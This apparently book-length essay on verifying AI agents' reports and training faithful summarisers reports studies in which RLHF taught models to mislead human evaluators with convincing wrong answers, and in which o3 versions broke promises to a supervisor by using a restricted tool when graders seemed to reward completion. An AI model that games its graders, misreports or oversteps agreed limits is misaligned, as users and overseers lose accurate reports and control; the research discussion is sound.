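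The department's original reasoning is now less convincing. In the proposal, quoted in Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the department said that every study it reviewed had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Machine translation has improved greatly since then, but the rare errors that remain are easy to miss. The rule sensibly requires review based on what the text is for, so nobody has to notice that a translation looks suspicious.

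The review requirement protects people only when a health provider uses the machine translation. A patient who asks a personal agent to explain an English consent form gets no such review, and neither does a shop that buys lamps. The shop's owner can still apply the three conditions, and the lamp contract meets all of them.

### Checking a sample

Paying a person to check every report from an agent may cost too much, but checking a random sample can help estimate the agent's error rate. If 1% of its reports were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no errors in such a sample therefore supports an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after finding no errors in *n* reports is 3/*n*.

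The owner doesn't need such a low limit. Approving lamp orders unchecked is worthwhile if the error rate is below about 9%, and 32 reports with no errors are enough to support a rate that low. At five minutes per report, a colleague can check all 32 in less than three hours. The owner then has evidence of how reliable the reports are, which deliveries never provide.

The sample gives much less information about unusual documents. Suppose that 1% of an importer's reports concern long Japanese contracts and the rest concern routine price lists. A random sample of 300 reports would include about three on the contracts. Even if all three were right, the error rate for reports on such contracts could be as high as 63% at the same level of confidence. The importer should sample the contract reports separately or have someone check all of them.

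An imperfect checker weakens the result too. If the checker catches only 45% of the agent's errors, a clean sample of 300 supports a true error rate below about 2.2%, not 1%. The result also applies only to the agent that produced the sample, so the owner would have to take a new sample after a major update. Sampling measures errors but doesn't prevent them in unchecked orders, so it suits frequent small purchases better than a three-year contract.

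### Choosing a second reader for the lamp order

The owner can use different readers for different parts of the order, depending on what an error would cost.

| Part of the order | If the agent is wrong | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Returns rule | The shop keeps lamps it can't sell | A colleague reads the sentence and the surrounding page |
| Supply contract | The shop must buy 600 more lamps | A second model reads everything, then a lawyer answers selected questions |
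| Firmware | An attacker may gain access to the lamps | A second model with a different decompiler, and a trial on one lamp |
| Repeat order on unchanged terms | A small loss, if any | Software compares the terms, and a colleague checks a sample |

The returns rule is the easiest decision because five minutes of a colleague's time should cost far less than £61, the limit calculated earlier for a good check.

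The contract is worth spending more to check. If 200 unwanted lamps cost the shop £2,000, another 600 might cost £6,000. At the same rates as in that calculation, the check would be worth up to £221. That might pay for a lawyer to answer two questions, such as what counts as a "material" unpaid invoice and how to deliver the letter, but probably not to read all 40 pages. Using a model to choose the questions is a compromise, because the lawyer may never see a clause that both models missed. An owner who could not afford to take 600 unwanted lamps should pay for the full reading or ask the maker to delete the renewal clause.

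Hiring a human specialist to check the firmware would probably cost more than the order earns. A second model is affordable but may miss the same problems as the first, so checking the maker's signature and trying the firmware on one lamp are still useful.

### Trusting the second reader

One might object that a second reader doesn't solve the problem, because an owner who could not judge the agent's report cannot judge the colleague's either. A third reader could check the second, but would then need checking too, and so on without end.

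A second reader can reduce wrong orders without being fully trustworthy, provided its errors differ from the agent's. That is enough to answer the objection, because the owner doesn't need certainty. If the second reader and the agent disagree, the owner also has enough reason to delay an order, even without knowing which is right.

Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose 5% of orders are wrong and the second reader wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If it catches 90% of the agent's errors, about 0.6% of the orders it accepts will be wrong. If it catches only 45%, about 3.1% will be wrong, not much better than the original 5%. The owner would see two matching reports in either case and might feel equally reassured.

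The owner can roughly estimate the second reader's catch rate by planting errors. For example, a colleague could confirm the translations of 20 Japanese sentences, and the owner could then reverse the meaning of half the translations and give them to a second model with the original sentences. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, for example by sending the colleague the wrong page. The owner could measure the second rate too. Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because the agent's own mistakes are the kind that other language models are also likely to make.

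An owner who consults a professional can rely on more than a test. A solicitor has qualifications that the owner can look up, and usually has insurance that can compensate a client for negligent advice. Liability of roughly this kind made Erlei's experimental markets more efficient. An owner who consults two AI models may have no comparable claim against either developer. Kim and colleagues also found that as models become more accurate, their remaining errors become more alike, so agreement between better models is not necessarily more informative.

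## Training models with graders who have not read the source

A second reader can catch a single bad report, but training can change how an agent writes all its reports. Training depends on graders, the people or programs that score a model's answers while it learns. If graders can't tell which reports are faithful, training on their scores can't teach the model to be faithful.

### How scores change a model

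In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, people rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Asking a person about every answer would be too slow, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgments. The original model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

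The argument for worrying about graders who lack the source has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Graders reward reports that look right to them.
2. Graders who have not read the source cannot see some of the errors in a report.
3. Training on their scores therefore favours reports that satisfy them, whether or not the reports are faithful.

There is good evidence that graders reward what looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how students judged whether computer programs were correct. The students mostly ran a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed two easy tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49).

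The premise about unseen errors holds for any error that leaves a report looking like a correct one, such as a missing returns rule. A reader can catch some other errors from general knowledge, as the shop owner does.

Like an owner's approvals, graders' scores help only if graders reject a larger share of unfaithful reports than of faithful ones. If the two shares are equal, training neither encourages nor discourages faithfulness, and the model improves only at what graders can judge, such as clarity. Training makes reports less faithful only if graders prefer unfaithful ones. That could happen with the lamp order, because "terms are standard, ready to order" is more pleasant to read than a list of warnings.

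### Graders who read only part of a book

In an early OpenAI study, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books using graders who had not read the whole book. The books averaged more than 100,000 words. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Graders compared summaries with the text the model had received, which came from the book at the lowest level but consisted only of other summaries at higher levels. Having graders read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

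In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, and human summaries sometimes received the same scores. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often left out important details. Graders who knew only parts of a book could therefore teach the model a good deal, although they had checked the lowest-level summaries against the book's text.

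Graders who have not read the source can miss errors that it would reveal. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A grader with the same passage could easily have approved that. A grader who had read only the lamp contract's renewal clause would accept "give notice", because the definition that requires a signed letter is on another page. If a low-level summary had dropped the 90-day deadline, graders of the higher-level summaries could not have noticed.

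Graders can also miss errors when they have the source. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), writers produced summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Graders who could read the original text found the flaw only 27% of the time. When they also saw eight criticisms written by a model that had read the text, they found it 45% of the time. About the same share of the criticisms they submitted were valid with help (71%) as without (73%), so they were not simply accepting every criticism the model wrote.

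Most of the model's criticisms concerned missing content, which graders cannot detect without the source. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could sometimes recognise a flawed summary but not state the flaw. A model's failure to name a problem is therefore weak evidence that a report is complete.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when training rewards answers that merely look right. They trained two small models. Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs. Two reward models scored the arguments, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on visitors' choices between pairs of AI answers on the website Chatbot Arena. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests.

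People then judged the answers without knowing whether they came from before or after training. The 35 readers had three minutes for texts of about 5,000 tokens, which take most people around 15 minutes to read. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each.

| Task and source of the reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
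|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Texts, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' answers after training, though the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The trained models were better at inventing or selecting evidence that persuaded people, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less.

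Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward models for the text task never received the text. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens, too few to answer roughly 87% of the questions. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic design, but did not mention this in the original paper.

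Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full text to both the model and its grader. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gain reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human study or test the other two versions.

Their criticism weakens the claim that standard training misleads people, but it makes the experiment more relevant to graders who lack the source. In another run, they used the newer model but withheld the texts again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. This fits the more cautious conclusion that graders without the source fail to teach models to be faithful, but don't necessarily teach them to be unfaithful. The run can't isolate the grader's effect because the model couldn't see most of the text either.

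### When a model follows its grader

A model might also learn to work out what its grader wants and do that, even when its user wants something else. This is hard to detect because a model that is honest for its own sake behaves the same in training as one that is honest because graders reward honesty.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that graders reward finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on invented documents implying the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could not complete without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

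| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when documents said graders reward completion | Broke it when documents said graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about graders. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in the average of 14 coding tests where graders and users preferred different programming styles. Preferences that didn't involve a grader had a much steadier effect. In one example, chosen for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one because stray text in the request suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

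These were unfinished versions of o3 without safety training, and none of the tests involved reporting on a document, so the results don't show that current agents misreport what they read. But they suggest that good behaviour under a careful grader may not carry over to situations where no one can check, such as the shop owner's order.

### Giving the grader the source

A grader can read Japanese documents that the owner will never be able to read. Developers choose their training documents in advance, so they can pick pages with professional translations, contracts that lawyers have annotated, or firmware whose source code they have. They pay for this once, and every later user of the model benefits.

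Employing experts to grade millions of reports would still be too expensive, so developers need software that compares each claim with the source. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained such a checker from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, reads a document and a claim with a known correct verdict. It writes out its reasoning, an explanation and its own verdict on whether the document supports the claim.
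2. Software discards examples with a wrong verdict, an unhelpful explanation or too little variety, which cuts the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.
3. The small model learns to imitate the examples that remain.
4. It then makes several attempts at judging each of a further set of claims. An attempt earns one point for the right verdict, one if its explanation leads an untrained copy of the small model to the right verdict, and one for correct formatting. Training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

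Suppose the claim is "The shop can return 200 lamps" and the document is the maker's page. The checker would earn one point for rejecting the claim and another if its explanation, such as "orders of fewer than 300 cannot be returned", led the untrained copy to reject the claim too.

On 12 sets of test claims, the checker averaged 86.4 out of 100, compared with 56.3 for the original Llama model and 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. Both kinds of training contributed, since the average fell to 83.4 without the imitation in step 3 and to 82.6 without the scored attempts in step 4. The point for explanations depends on an untrained copy that can also read the document, so a high score doesn't show that an explanation would help the shop owner, who can't.

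### From a checker to a more faithful writer

A checker's verdicts can train a model that writes reports. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), four small models summarised news stories and chat conversations. GPT-4o read each source and marked the words in the summary that conflicted with it. Training then made the words of clean summaries more likely and the marked words less likely.

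The most stable of their three methods works by reducing a penalty. If *p* is the probability the model gives to a word and *ε* is the weight on flawed summaries, the penalties are

- −(1 − ε) × log *p* for each word of a clean summary
- −ε × log(1 − *p*) for each marked word of a flawed summary.

Suppose a summary wrongly says that the shop "can" return the lamps. If the model gave "can" a probability of 0.9 and *ε* is 0.5, the penalty for that word is about 1.15. It falls to about 0.05 if training lowers the probability to 0.1. The unmarked words in that summary carry no penalty, so the model isn't trained to avoid what it got right.

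On the chat conversations, training that also used the marked errors raised the faithfulness score of Llama 3.1 8B from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B from 4.04 to 4.17, compared with training only on the clean summaries. But GPT-4o marked the errors and also gave the scores, and Huang and colleagues did not verify its marks. Scores from a separate detector, AlignScore, also improved, while those from a third measure mostly did not.

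In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) planted errors in good summaries so that they would not have to find any. They used software to replace names and figures with false ones and to add unsupported material, then trained models to prefer the originals. The table shows the share of statements that GPT-4o judged to be supported by the source.

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Original model | Trained on good summaries only | Trained to prefer good summaries to altered ones |
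|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The altered summaries produced no measurable gain in the two larger models. Commercial agents run on models much larger than these, so these gains don't reliably predict how much the same training would help them. Summaries with heavier alterations helped the smallest model less, perhaps because it could identify them by style without attending to the facts.

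### What a grader with the source still misses

Omissions remain hard to score. Training that rewards reports for having no unsupported claims favours reports that say very little, because every extra claim could lose the reward. Lakara and colleagues found that very short summaries tended to score as faithful, so they averaged that score with a rating for completeness. They rated completeness against a model summary, which a developer could commission for each training contract, but its writer would have to guess which terms matter to a particular shop. Scoring reports under fixed headings, such as returns and duration, might work better, though none of these studies tried it.

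Training can also leave a model with the errors its checker misses. Suppose 5% of an agent's reports are wrong and the checker recognises 80% of those errors. If training removed every error the checker could recognise, only 1% of reports would be wrong, but the checker would catch none of them. An owner should therefore avoid using that checker, and perhaps any model trained on its verdicts, as a second reader. In practice more than 1% of reports could be wrong, because training can also produce new errors that pass the checker, like the faulty programs that passed the students' tests.

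Agents may also read documents unlike those used in training. Huang and colleagues used news and conversations, and FaithLens handles only text, so their results provide little evidence about a scanned Japanese contract or a firmware file. The grader also needs the original page. If it receives the same converted text as the agent, it will reward a report that omits whatever the converter removed.

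Developers can lose the benefit of informed graders if they later train on ratings from users. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the original experiment reflects standard training, but they accept that optimising for user feedback has given deployed systems an incentive to mislead people. The shop owner might rate "terms are standard, ready to order" highly once 200 working lamps arrive, which would reward the agent for leaving out the returns rule.
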